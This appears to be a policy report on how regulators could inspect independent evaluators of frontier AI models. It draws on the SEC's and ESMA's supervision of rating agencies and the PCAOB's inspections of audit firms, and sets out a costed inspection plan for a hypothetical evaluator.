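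The SEC doesn't assess the quality of ratings, but insurance regulators have treated an agency's registration with the SEC as sufficient. The NAIC has recognised that this could amount to "blind reliance" and is drafting its own checks on the agencies, which it hopes to adopt before the end of 2026. It has reason to act quickly, because small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings (those the public can't see) on insurers' investments. The Bank for International Settlements has also warned that ratings of private loans may be "systemically" inflated, according to an October 2025 Financial Times article included in a collection of documents published by ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator.

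California's designation of AI auditors could cause the same confusion. If the state checks only an auditor's paperwork, insurers and government buyers may still treat designation as evidence that the auditor's tests are sound. The state should publish what it has checked, and other regulators should ask what was checked before relying on a designation.

### The 10% rule

Unlike ISO/IEC 17025, the SEC's rules set a numerical limit on financial dependence. An agency may not issue or maintain a rating requested by a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year.

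Egan-Jones asked for a temporary exemption after a client unexpectedly ordered a large number of ratings in late 2025, and the SEC refused in March 2026. Egan-Jones complained that the rule falls hardest on small firms, which is fair, since a single order could not push S&P over the limit. It also said that most of its clients are investors, who have less reason to want a flattering rating. This objection is weaker, because an insurer that owns a bond may also want a high rating to reduce the capital it must hold.

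Requiring each client to provide less than 10% of revenue wouldn't work for AI evaluators yet. An evaluator funded entirely by developers' fees would need at least 11 paying clients, and there aren't that many frontier developers.

In August 2026 the SEC also refused to register Egan-Jones for government bonds and asset-backed securities, two classes it had lost more than a decade earlier. *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS* (Corso, 2026) reported that the application contained inaccurate information about the firm's work on asset-backed securities. The firm kept its other registrations. *Egan-Jones Taps Ex-SEC Examiner To Oversee Ratings* (Jarvis, 2026) reported that it soon hired a former branch chief from the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings as its senior director of ratings. The firm may have wanted someone who knows the rules, but other examiners will have noticed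 that agencies hire former examiners.

### Five days of pressure at S&P

In July 2017 an issuer hired S&P to rate a security backed by unusually large home loans. S&P hadn't rated a deal of this type for more than two years, and its commercial staff thought the job was very good for business, according to NYU Law's *Defendant Name*. Chief Investment Officer's *S&P Global Settles SEC Conflict of Interest Charges* reported that S&P first told the issuer that parts of the security met its minimum requirement for AAA, its highest rating.

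The preliminary rating contained a calculation error. Commercial staff repeatedly pressed the analysts to keep the rating over five days in August, according to FinanceFeeds' *S&P Global Ratings fined $2.5m for conflict of interest in mortgage-backed security*. They did so even though S&P already required messages between the two departments to be "chaperoned" by compliance staff (Appel, 2022, *S&P Global fined $2.5M over conflict of interest lapses*).

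S&P itself reported the matter to the SEC. The case ended in November 2022, more than five years after the events, with a censure and a $2.5 million penalty. S&P neither admitted nor denied the allegations (S&P Global, 2022). The penalty equaled roughly two hours of the company's revenue, which was about $11 billion that year.

In 2024 S&P paid eight times as much, $20 million, for failing to preserve electronic messages. The SEC fined Moody's the same amount, and the fines against all six agencies involved totalled about $49 million, according to RTTNews' *SEC Fines Moody's, S&P, Other Credit Rating Agencies Over Recordkeeping Failures*. The amounts don't reliably show how seriously the SEC takes each offence, since S&P had voluntarily reported the 2017 pressure and cooperated. Still, there is good reason to punish missing messages heavily, because without them examiners may be unable to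 prove that anyone pressed an analyst.

### The EU's single supervisor

In 2011 the EU made one body, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), responsible for registering and supervising rating agencies. An agency therefore can't benefit from a lenient national supervisor, as notified bodies could before the PIP scandal. ESMA concentrates on the firms and activities it considers riskiest, and isn't obliged to examine every agency fully each year. It covers its costs by charging agencies fees linked to their revenue. It can demand records, inspect premises, impose fines of up to 20% of an agency's annual turnover, and withdraw registration.

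EU law also forbids ESMA from interfering with ratings or methods, but it requires the methods to be rigorous, systematic and validated against historical experience, including by back-testing (comparing past ratings with what later happened). ESMA can therefore ask an agency to prove that its method works, without telling it which method to use. This gives ESMA more to examine than the SEC has. The EU approach is the better model for AI evaluators, whose methods change too fast for officials to prescribe.

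The two regulators also cooperate. They and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority each chair a group of supervisors that shares information about one of the three large agencies.

In its best-known case on conflicts of interest, ESMA fined five Moody's companies in Europe a total of about €3.7 million in March 2021. Since 2013, EU law has barred an agency from issuing a new rating of a company if anyone who owns at least 10% of the agency also owns at least 10% of that company or sits on its board. Smaller overlaps must be disclosed. ESMA found that Moody's had issued ratings despite such conflicts, had failed to disclose others and had inadequate procedures for catching them.

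ESMA could establish the breach by comparing lists of shareholders and directors with a list of ratings, much as the FCC did with the ownership of Chinese laboratories. It didn't have to show that a shareholder had influenced any rating. Even so, the fine came almost eight years after the rule took effect. It was also less than 0.1% of the $7.7 billion in revenue that Moody's (2026) reported for 2025. Neither this fine nor S&P's seems large enough to deter a big agency by itself, though the publicity may have hurt the two agencies more.

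### Whether ratings improved

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared American corporate bond ratings before and after the Act and found no evidence that they had become more accurate. Afterwards, agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, in which they rated a bond as risky but the borrower did not default within a year. Markets also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that the downgrades contained less new information.

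Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) concluded that credit rating agencies became more cautious after the Dodd-Frank Act to protect themselves. An agency that expects blame for a missed default, but not for an unnecessary warning, can reduce its risk by rating everyone lower. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small share of the ratings market. Becker and Milbourn's work on competition suggests that Moody's and S&P had more reason to protect their reputations in those industries.

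*The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (DeHaan, 2017) was more favourable, finding that corporate ratings performed better on several measures after the crisis, although debt markets relied on them less. The two studies use different measures and comparison periods, and an agency can get better at ranking borrowers while also becoming too harsh on average.

Neither study isolates the effect of annual examinations, because Dodd-Frank also made agencies easier to sue and the crisis had badly damaged their reputations. Both studies concern corporate bonds, whereas the worst failures before 2008 were in mortgage securities. This evidence therefore doesn't establish whether SEC examinations made ratings better or worse.

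If a regulator punished AI evaluators only for missing a danger, the evaluators might label every model dangerous, and developers and governments would soon stop listening to them. An examiner should therefore check for unsupported warnings as well as unsupported reassurance.

### What an annual examination can catch

Examiners do best when a fault leaves a record.

| Fault | Example at a rating agency | Record that could expose it |
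|---|---|---|
| A personal stake in the result | An analyst voted while owning the company's securities | Share statements and committee minutes |
| Commercial pressure | S&P's sales staff pressed analysts in 2017 | Messages, if the agency keeps them |
| Part of the method left out | A mistake lasted about five years | The rating file, if it is in the sample |
| An unexplained adjustment | A medium-sized agency went outside its own published range | The missing explanation |
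| A judgement shaded towards the client | Unknown | Usually none |

The unexplained adjustment shows the limit of what examiners can catch. They criticised the agency because it hadn't recorded a reason for departing from its published range. If the analyst had added two plausible sentences of explanation, they probably wouldn't have criticised it, even if the real reason was to please the client. Examiners who can't question the method have little basis for challenging a well-written excuse. They would have the same difficulty with the director of Calder, the hypothetical evaluator, who chose the milder of two accurate summaries.

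The SEC's rules bar anyone who sells a credit rating agency's services from taking part in its ratings. At Calder, the director probably both negotiates access with the developer and approves the report. An AI regulator could require different people to do these jobs, and check drafts for changes the negotiator made to the findings. A five-person group couldn't separate the roles completely, but it could ask someone outside the organisation to approve the final wording.

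Frontier AI evaluators produce so few reports that an examiner could read every one, along with its test logs, whereas SEC examiners rely on a sample. Because there are so few evaluators, readers of anonymous findings would either guess which one was meant or suspect them all. The regulator should therefore name each evaluator in its findings, after giving it a chance to reply.

All of this depends on the regulator keeping enough skilled staff. GAO reported that about 12% of the SEC's employees left through voluntary departure programmes in fiscal year 2025. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* reported that the agency brought 22% fewer enforcement actions in its latest fiscal year than in the year before. Both figures cover the whole SEC, so they don't establish that its examinations of rating agencies have become weaker. GAO must review the SEC's procedures and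 its supervision of its own examiners at least every three years, which gives Congress a way to learn of any such weakening. California's laws on AI auditors don't provide for a similar review of the agency that will supervise those auditors.

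## How public inspectors check audit firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects American audit firms. Its inspectors name each firm in a public report and judge whether the firm's evidence supported its conclusions. The SEC does neither in its reports on rating agencies. Brundage and colleagues modeled their proposed "auditor of auditors" for AI on the PCAOB.

A public company hires and pays the outside auditor that checks its accounts, so auditors have much the same conflict of interest as AI evaluators. Until 2002, American audit firms supervised one another through peer review. Lizárraga, then an SEC commissioner, described this in *Integrity And Transparency In Financial Reporting* as a "self-policing system" that was "rife with conflicts of interest". After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created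 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors of public companies.

### What the inspectors read

Every year, the PCAOB inspects each firm that regularly audits more than 100 public companies. It inspects other firms at least every three years, with a few exceptions. According to PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the inspectors choose which completed audits to review, and the firm has no say. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) covers 64 KPMG audits. Inspectors picked 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a special team picked the other four to study current topics, such as audit work that firms send to offshore service centres. Because some picks are random, a firm can't safely neglect its simpler clients.

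The inspectors read only part of each audit, usually the accounts most likely to be wrong. They study the working papers, which are the auditor's record of its tests, evidence and conclusions, and interview the people who did the work. If something seems to be missing, they discuss it with the firm, then put it in writing so the firm can reply. The firm can also challenge a draft of the report before the Board issues it.

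Inspectors have only the papers the auditor kept and the audited company's public statements. They can't question the company's managers or examine its accounting records. So they may find that an auditor accepted the company's value for the goods in a warehouse without enough testing, but they often can't tell whether that value was wrong.

### What stays private

Part I of the report is public. Part I.A lists audits in which the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits on this list. Part I.B covers other breaches of the standards, and Part I.C covers breaches of the independence rules, such as financial ties to a client. The report names the audit firm but calls its clients "Issuer A", "Issuer B" and so on.

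Part II covers weaknesses in the firm's quality control, for example in how it supervises staff or decides partners' pay. By law it stays private if the firm fixes the weaknesses to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months. This year PCAOB released additional parts of two earlier reports because the firms had missed that deadline. But investors may wait a year to learn of a serious weakness, and they never learn of one that the firm fixes in time. They therefore can't distinguish a firm that had no weaknesses from one that repaired several.

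### The latest deficiency rates

The newest reports on the six largest firms came out on 13 August 2026 and cover inspections carried out in 2025. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these deficiency rates:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
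| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four's deficiency rate drifted down during the 2010s and then rose sharply in the early 2020s, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*, so part of the recent improvement only reverses that rise. Smaller firms do worse. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported a rate of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

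None of these figures is the rate for all audits, because inspectors mainly choose audits where they expect problems. KPMG's reports show that over three years, inspectors found deficiencies in 31 of the 139 audits they picked for risk (22%) and in 5 of the other 47 (11%). The published rate therefore probably overstates how often such deficiencies occur across all KPMG's audits. The gap varies by year, though, and in 2023 both groups had a rate of about 26%.

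The random picks alone are too few to establish how often a firm's audits are deficient. All 12 of KPMG's passed in 2025, but if 22% of its audits had been deficient, 12 random picks would still all have passed about one time in 20 (0.78¹²). Inspectors also miss faults in the parts of an audit they don't read, which lowers the deficiency rate they report.

### Whether the 2025 fall is real

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the Board for 12 years, finds the drop from 20% to 8% hard to believe. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he puts the odds that chance explains the drop at 1 in 14,000. That calculation holds only if inspectors picked similar audits in both years, and the Board warns that its results aren't necessarily comparable over time.

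Kramer also noticed that the previous year's four reports all had the same date, while this year's are dated between 21 May and 22 July, with EY's last. He suspects that firms persuaded the Board or the SEC to remove findings, but admits this is speculation. EY's rate fell the most, and the Board's new chair spent 40 years at EY. Kramer wants to know whether the chair stayed out of decisions on his old firm.

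The timing counts against his theory. In September 2025, months before the new chair took office, the Board's acting chair said early results for the six firms were already better than in 2024 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, 2025). EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Some of the improvement is probably real, but outsiders can't tell how much, because the law keeps draft reports and firms' challenges secret.

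### Whether inspection improves audits

A falling deficiency rate is weak evidence that audits have improved, even if inspectors are as strict as before. Firms may just have learned which documents inspectors like to see or, as Going Concern puts it, "figured out how to audit to the PCAOB's satisfaction".

Better evidence comes from auditors outside the United States. Foreign companies listed in the United States often use auditors in their own countries, and some governments refused to let the Board's inspectors in. China, for example, refused until 2022, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors that the Board could inspect with auditors it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more serious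 weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. He found no such difference before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the countries that let inspectors in already had better auditors. The prospect of inspection alone seems to have made auditors more careful.

The reports themselves may have had less effect. In 2010 Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found that companies didn't seem to treat the Board's reports as a useful signal of an auditor's quality. They also found that the public knew less about audit firms than it had under peer review, partly because the Board keeps quality-control weaknesses private. Peer review disciplined auditors poorly, but its reports gave an overall opinion on each firm, and the Board's reports don't.

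Christina Ho, a former Board member, argues that inspectors criticised auditors who had reached the right conclusion by other means, and that this helped push deficiency rates up even as fewer companies had to correct their accounts, according to Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*. The KPMG report gives her argument some support, since inspectors didn't establish that the auditor's opinion was wrong in any of the eight deficient audits. But an auditor can reach the right opinion by luck, and inspectors can't see the company's books to check whether the opinion was right.

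### How KPMG got the inspectors' lists

KPMG had done poorly in inspections and was eager to improve. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the Board. His new colleagues reminded him who paid his salary and told him to be loyal, according to SEC Actions' *KPMG Pays $50 Million to Settle PCAOB Case with SEC*. Sweet told them which of the firm's banking clients the Board planned to inspect that year. He also got confidential material from Cynthia Holder, who still worked at the Board and was looking for a job at KPMG.

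After Holder moved to KPMG, another Board employee, Jeffrey Wada, leaked inspection plans to her in 2016 and 2017. The SEC found that he too was seeking a job at KPMG when he leaked the 2017 plans. KPMG staff used the 2016 list to revise working papers for audits the firm had already signed, which substantially improved its inspection results that year. According to the SEC, others at KPMG discovered the scheme in 2017 and reported it to the firm's leaders before anyone could change that year's papers.

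KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in June 2019 and admitted the facts, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The investigation also found that auditors had cheated on training exams. Some lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, and at times passed with fewer than a quarter of the answers right.

But courts later threw out the criminal convictions. A jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a former KPMG partner, in March 2019. Wada was sentenced to nine months in prison and Middendorf to a year and a day, according to Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. Prosecutors had charged them with wire fraud, which requires the theft of property. After an appeals court ruled in another case that advance information about a regulator's plans isn't property, the government conceded that its evidence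 was insufficient. In December 2023 the appeals court sent the cases back for dismissal, King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* reported. Holder, Sweet and two former KPMG partners also had their convictions thrown out, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*.

A law that sets up inspections of AI evaluators should therefore make it an offence to leak inspection plans, so that prosecutors don't have to argue about whether the plans are property. Few people should see the plans, and evaluators should have to lock their records before inspectors choose which ones to review. Inspectors should have to wait before they can join an evaluator. That rule would have delayed Sweet's move, but Holder leaked while she still worked at the Board, so inspectors should also have to declare job talks and immediately give up any work on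 the prospective employer.

### Pressure on the Board in 2025 and 2026

Public companies and brokers pay most of the Board's costs through a levy. Because the Board doesn't depend on fees from the firms it inspects, it has less reason than an accreditor to please them. But the SEC appoints the Board's members and approves its budget, and politicians can weaken it.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have moved the Board's work to the SEC (Journal of Accountancy, *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*). In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled that this provision needed 60 votes (Flook, 2025, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*). The final law left the provision out.

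The Board survived, but its chair, Erica Williams, left under pressure that July. Cornerstone Research found that in 2025 the Board completed 28 auditing cases before she left and five afterwards. In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget 9.4% smaller than the previous year's and named four new members, leaving one from the old Board. The Board planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. In May the Financial Times reported that the Board was considering further, large cuts among its inspectors, who numbered about 500 in December, according to Canadian Accountant. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the Board said in August it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

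In Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins defends the smaller budget as fiscal discipline that doesn't detract from the Board's mission. Investors should worry less about the loss of 47 posts, which needn't ruin inspections, than about how firms have interpreted the changes. The law firm King & Spalding, quoted by CLS Blue Sky Blog, wrote in July that there had "never been a better time" to challenge the Board's findings.

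The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, also plans to examine fewer individual files and pay more attention to firms' quality-control systems, according to Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. A new quality-control standard takes effect on 15 December. Looking at the whole system could uncover causes that a single file doesn't reveal. But Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reported that Logothetis said in April that relying more on firms' own risk assessments might let the Board inspect more audits, so the final balance between file and system reviews is unclear. If file reviews shrink, more of what inspectors find will probably fall under Part II, where the public may never see it. The Board has asked for comments on how it should report under the new approach.

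### What AI evaluation lacks

File inspection works in auditing partly because auditors must keep records that an experienced auditor with no connection to the job could follow, and must store them for seven years. AI evaluators have no common rule on records, and California's ten-year rule for registered auditors may not cover tests of what a model can do. The gap in record-keeping is the easiest to close, since test software can log every attempt automatically.

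Common standards for AI evaluators will take longer to develop. When inspectors criticise KPMG, they cite the auditing standard it breached, and the same standard binds Deloitte. AI evaluators share no binding standard for their methods. An inspector could show that an evaluator hadn't followed its own method, but would have no agreed basis for calling the method too weak.

The Board can also compare many similar audits. In 2025 its inspectors looked at how KPMG had audited revenue at 43 companies, and seeing that many makes careless work easier to recognise. Frontier AI evaluators produce too few reports for such comparisons. Their deficiency rates would also be almost meaningless, since one faulty report would raise the rate from 0% to 25% for an evaluator that produces four a year.

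## Planning inspections of a frontier AI evaluator

Suppose Calder, the hypothetical evaluator, has been accredited and has grown to 40 staff. It tests models for three developers and publishes ten reports a year. The inspection plan and its figures are also invented, except for the steps credited to a named source.

### How many reports to check

Suppose Calder softens a share p of its reports to please clients, and an inspector who re-checks a softened report notices with probability d. A check of one randomly drawn report then succeeds with probability p × d, and n independently drawn checks catch at least one softened report with probability:

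1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If p is 0.1 and d is 0.5, each check has a 5% chance of catching a softened report. The chance of catching at least one is 23% with five checks (1 − 0.95⁵) and 64% with 20.

The formula assumes a large pool of reports, but Calder publishes only ten a year, so a p of 0.1 means one softened report a year. Inspectors who check five of the ten have a 50% chance of picking that report and, if they pick it, a 50% chance of noticing the softening, or 25% overall. Checking all ten raises the overall chance to 50%. It also means there is no secret list of chosen files that someone could leak, as happened with KPMG.

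After that, further checks of the same kind add little. An inspector who missed the softening because the file looked complete will probably miss it on a second reading. Better methods help more. Suppose comparing drafts catches 40% of softened reports, re-grading the model's answers catches 30%, and rerunning the test catches 50%. If the three methods fail for unrelated reasons, together they catch 1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5), or 79%. By contrast, 20 checks with a d of 0.02 would succeed about 4% of the time.

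Inspectors will also raise false alarms. If the combined check wrongly flags one honest report in ten, Calder's nine honest reports will produce an average of 0.9 false flags a year, compared with 0.79 correct ones. More than half the flags would be wrong, so a flag should lead to an inquiry before any sanction.

### A year of inspections

Inspectors can review an evaluator's documents or repeat its work. Reviewing documents is cheaper and can expose pressure from a client, but repeating the work can expose a wrong result even when the documents look perfect. Brundage and colleagues suggest that their proposed oversight body consider having a separate auditor, with equivalent access, repeat an audit.

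Calder's plan uses both methods.

| Step | Timing | Notice | Method | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review contracts, accounts and staff declarations | Every January | Announced | Documents and interviews | 6 |
| Check each of the ten reports | Within a month of publication | Calder knows it will happen | Drafts, test plan and a re-graded sample of answers | 60 |
| Repeat three reports in full, one per client | Within two months of publication | Calder learns which ones after locking its records | Re-performance by another evaluator | 120 |
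| Watch a test at a developer's site | Once a year | One day | Observation | 10 |
| Visit Calder during live evaluations, twice | Random dates | None | Current drafts, messages and interviews | 4 |
| Follow up complaints and other events | As they arise | Depends on the case | Either | 40 |

Inspectors would gain little from arriving unannounced in January, because Calder can't rewrite its bank statements and its finance manager needs to be there. Surprise matters more for drafts and messages, which staff could alter before a visit. At a developer's site, security staff have to clear visitors, so the inspectors would get clearance at the start of the year and then give a day's notice.

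The inspectors plan to repeat the evaluation behind one report for each of the three clients, because a random draw of three reports could leave out a client. For two clients, they pick the report where a mistake would do the most harm. For the third, they draw one at random, as the PCAOB does with some audits.

Before each evaluation, Calder also files a plan with the inspectors that lists its questions, its measures and the results that would count as bad. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, called pre-registration, to stop evaluators from adjusting their criteria after seeing the results. It also lets an inspector notice a test that Calder planned but never reported.

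### Signs of weakening independence

Published reports often don't contain the information an inspector needs. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it analysed left out crucial context such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access. The inspectors would therefore look for the following signs in Calder's records.

| Sign | Record that would show it | Innocent explanation | Check that separates the two |
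|---|---|---|---|
| The final report is milder than the first draft | Time-stamped drafts and the developer's comments | The developer corrected a factual error | Trace each milder sentence to a correction or a new result |
| Calder drops a test after a client objects | The filed test plan, messages and meeting notes | The test was faulty | See whether Calder dropped it for other clients too, and have another evaluator run it |
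| One client's share of income rises | Invoices, bank statements and records of free credits | Another client left, or this one released more models | Compare fees per report, and repeat tests from before and after the rise |
| Staff leave to join clients | Declarations of job talks and a list of where leavers went | Few other employers need their skills | Compare the date the talks began with the reports they worked on, and repeat the main tests |
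| Access shrinks and Calder doesn't comment | Requests, refusals and access logs | The update was small and needed less testing | See whether Calder recorded that reason at the time and narrowed its conclusions |
| Calder's results are milder than other evaluators' on the same model | Both reports, with model versions and settings | The evaluators used different tasks or software | Have each evaluator run the other's tests on the same archived version |

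Developers often have a say in the final wording, which makes changes between drafts hard to interpret. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before, but that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish. OpenAI told Reuters it wasn't seeking to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But a person familiar with past dealings with the labs said that material the labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

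Calder should therefore file its first complete draft with the inspectors before the developer sees it, and keep every comment it receives. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to document companies' responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final audit record. The inspectors could also hold Calder to SecureBio's published rules. SecureBio does not let developers redact unfavourable findings, and it tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

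A client's share of Calder's income is hard to judge on its own, because the largest of Calder's three developer clients will always provide at least a third of what the three pay. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically limit one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, and that frontier AI may need a higher limit. To keep each developer at 15%, Calder would have to earn 55% of its income elsewhere. Inspectors can learn more from a sudden rise in a client's share, provided they count all the business Calder does with that client. Accenture, for example, evaluates Anthropic's models and also has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that the companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address this potential conflict.

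An evaluator may accept poor access because it has no bargaining power. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The inspectors shouldn't punish Calder for accepting poor access, but they should object if it didn't disclose the problem or drew the same conclusions as before. SecureBio handled its four days with Astra better, because it reduced the scope of its assessment and disclosed the lost time.

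Results that make a model look less dangerous need the most careful check. Suppose Calder reports that a model solved 40% of its hacking tasks, while another evaluator reports 55% on different tasks. If the model solves 54% of Calder's tasks when the other evaluator runs them with its own software, and 41% of the other evaluator's tasks with Calder's software, the software explains most of the gap. The inspectors would still want to know whether Calder used the same software for every client, since a weak setup for one favoured client would also produce a low score.

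This comparison is possible only if both reports describe what the evaluators tested. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes a suitable minimum, including the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so others can judge the quality of the work.

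Comparing drafts won't catch a director who writes the mild version first, and Calder will learn what the inspectors look for. Brundage and colleagues warn about this general problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which people work to satisfy a measure once it becomes a target. Half of the inspector-days in the inspection plan for Calder therefore go to repeating tests.

### Inspecting after model updates

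Suppose developers replace their models after four months and Calder publishes reports steadily through the year. At an annual inspection, two thirds of the year's reports will describe models that developers have already replaced. Inspectors may still learn something about Calder from mistakes in those reports, but corrections will come too late for most users.

For audits of AI developers, Brundage and colleagues propose periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. A similar split would work for Calder. Inspectors can leave its finances until January, but they need to check its reports soon after publication.

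If a developer updates a model and Calder says its old report still applies, the inspectors should check that claim promptly. They don't need to react to every update, but Brundage and colleagues point out that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

A corrected report, a complaint or the departure of Calder's only specialist in a field should prompt a check even when no model has changed. So should outsiders quickly defeating a safeguard that Calder had called strong. Calder should report such events within days. California's AB 1405 gives registered auditors 90 days to report changes that materially affect their published details, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. That is too long for Calder, which would publish two or three more reports in that time.

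Inspecting only after releases would let developers determine when inspections happen. It would also miss work on models that a developer uses only internally. The random visits to Calder would cover some of this work. They should take place while an evaluation is under way, because the developer may later delete the intermediate versions of a model that Calder tested.

### Getting the records and the inspectors

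Nobody can repeat Calder's test without the model it tested. Calder usually has no copy, so its contract would have to require the developer to keep the exact version, with its safeguards and instructions, for perhaps two years. Charnock and colleagues support keeping superseded models accessible because it lets others replicate results and makes it harder for developers to disclose only favourable runs. But a developer may reasonably worry about keeping extra copies of a dangerous model. The developer could store the model on its own secure computers and let the second evaluator run the test there. The inspectors could check the model's digital fingerprint.

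Transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, are easier to keep but may contain trade secrets or dangerous biological information. A contract seen by Reuters can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Calder's contracts would need to state that giving material to inspectors doesn't count as publication. Charnock and colleagues describe safeguards from other industries that could protect sensitive files, including supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically and logs of who opened which file.

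The inspectors would also see confidential material from three rival developers. Reuters reported that the labs and evaluators had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If developers demanded the same of inspectors, Calder would need a separate inspector for each client's files. The lead inspector could then compare their findings without seeing the confidential material.

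Those inspectors would be hard to find, because there are few experts and many of them have ties to the developers. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave nobody to do the inspections.

Brundage and colleagues discuss the same shortage among auditors. They suggest that people who recently left a developer could take narrow technical roles but not lead an audit, and that academics could be trained to help with audits. In Calder's case, a former OpenAI engineer could check whether a log is complete, while someone with no recent ties to Calder or its clients decides what the evidence means. The lead inspector shouldn't own shares in any of the three developers.

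### Who should pay

The plan takes 240 inspector-days a year, slightly more than one full-time job. At $2,000 a day, it would cost $480,000 before computing costs, or 6% of Calder's income if Calder earns $8 million. A small nonprofit would struggle to pay that. Charging Calder for each visit would also give it a reason to resist extra checks.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Developers could choose to join and would pay a fee to fund the auditors. The fee could also fund inspections, but if membership stayed voluntary, a developer might leave after a harsh report. A compulsory levy on developers would be a more secure source of funding, but it would need legislation. If Calder's three clients split the cost of its inspections equally,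 each would pay $160,000 a year.

Funding inspections shouldn't give developers control of the inspection budget. Brundage and colleagues want the oversight body they propose to have several funding sources and a board with significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries. They also want it to pay more than government salaries, which would help it hire inspectors whom developers would otherwise recruit.

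### From correction to withdrawal

Brundage and colleagues would let their oversight body fine auditors, revoke their credentials or refer serious cases for enforcement. Calder's inspectors also need responses to smaller faults. The following scale is one possibility.

| Response | When to use it | What Calder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | An honest mistake | Publish a dated correction within five business days |
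| Closer checking | Repeated mistakes, or a milder draft it can't explain | Have another evaluator repeat its next three reports before it publishes them |
| Partial suspension | An unsound test, or no qualified person to run it | Stop offering that test as accredited work |
| Ban on one client | Evidence that a client influenced a finding | Do no accredited work for that client for a year |
| Full suspension | Doubts about several reports, or a refusal to hand over records | Stop all accredited work until it passes a new assessment |
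| Withdrawal | Deliberate falsification or concealment, or failure to correct serious faults | Tell all its clients and apply again from the beginning |

The inspectors needn't apply the sanctions in order. If Calder invented test results, they should fully suspend its accreditation that day and begin withdrawing it, with a hearing soon afterwards. For lesser faults, Calder should have a chance to reply before the sanction takes effect.

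Banning Calder from working for the developer would remove some of the developer's reward for pressuring it, because the developer could no longer use the evaluator that had given in. The ban would also cost Calder a large part of its income, so the inspectors would need firm evidence, such as a message demanding a change that the test results don't support. They should name the developer when they publish the decision, so that Calder doesn't take all the blame for pressure that came from its client.

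Fines are harder to set. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, calls the $745,000 fine on accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX insubstantial. The same fine would take more than 9% of Calder's annual income, but a tiny share of a large consultancy's. Linking fines to revenue would help, but for a nonprofit with small reserves, restrictions on its work are probably a better deterrent.

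### Withdrawing recognition when evaluators are scarce

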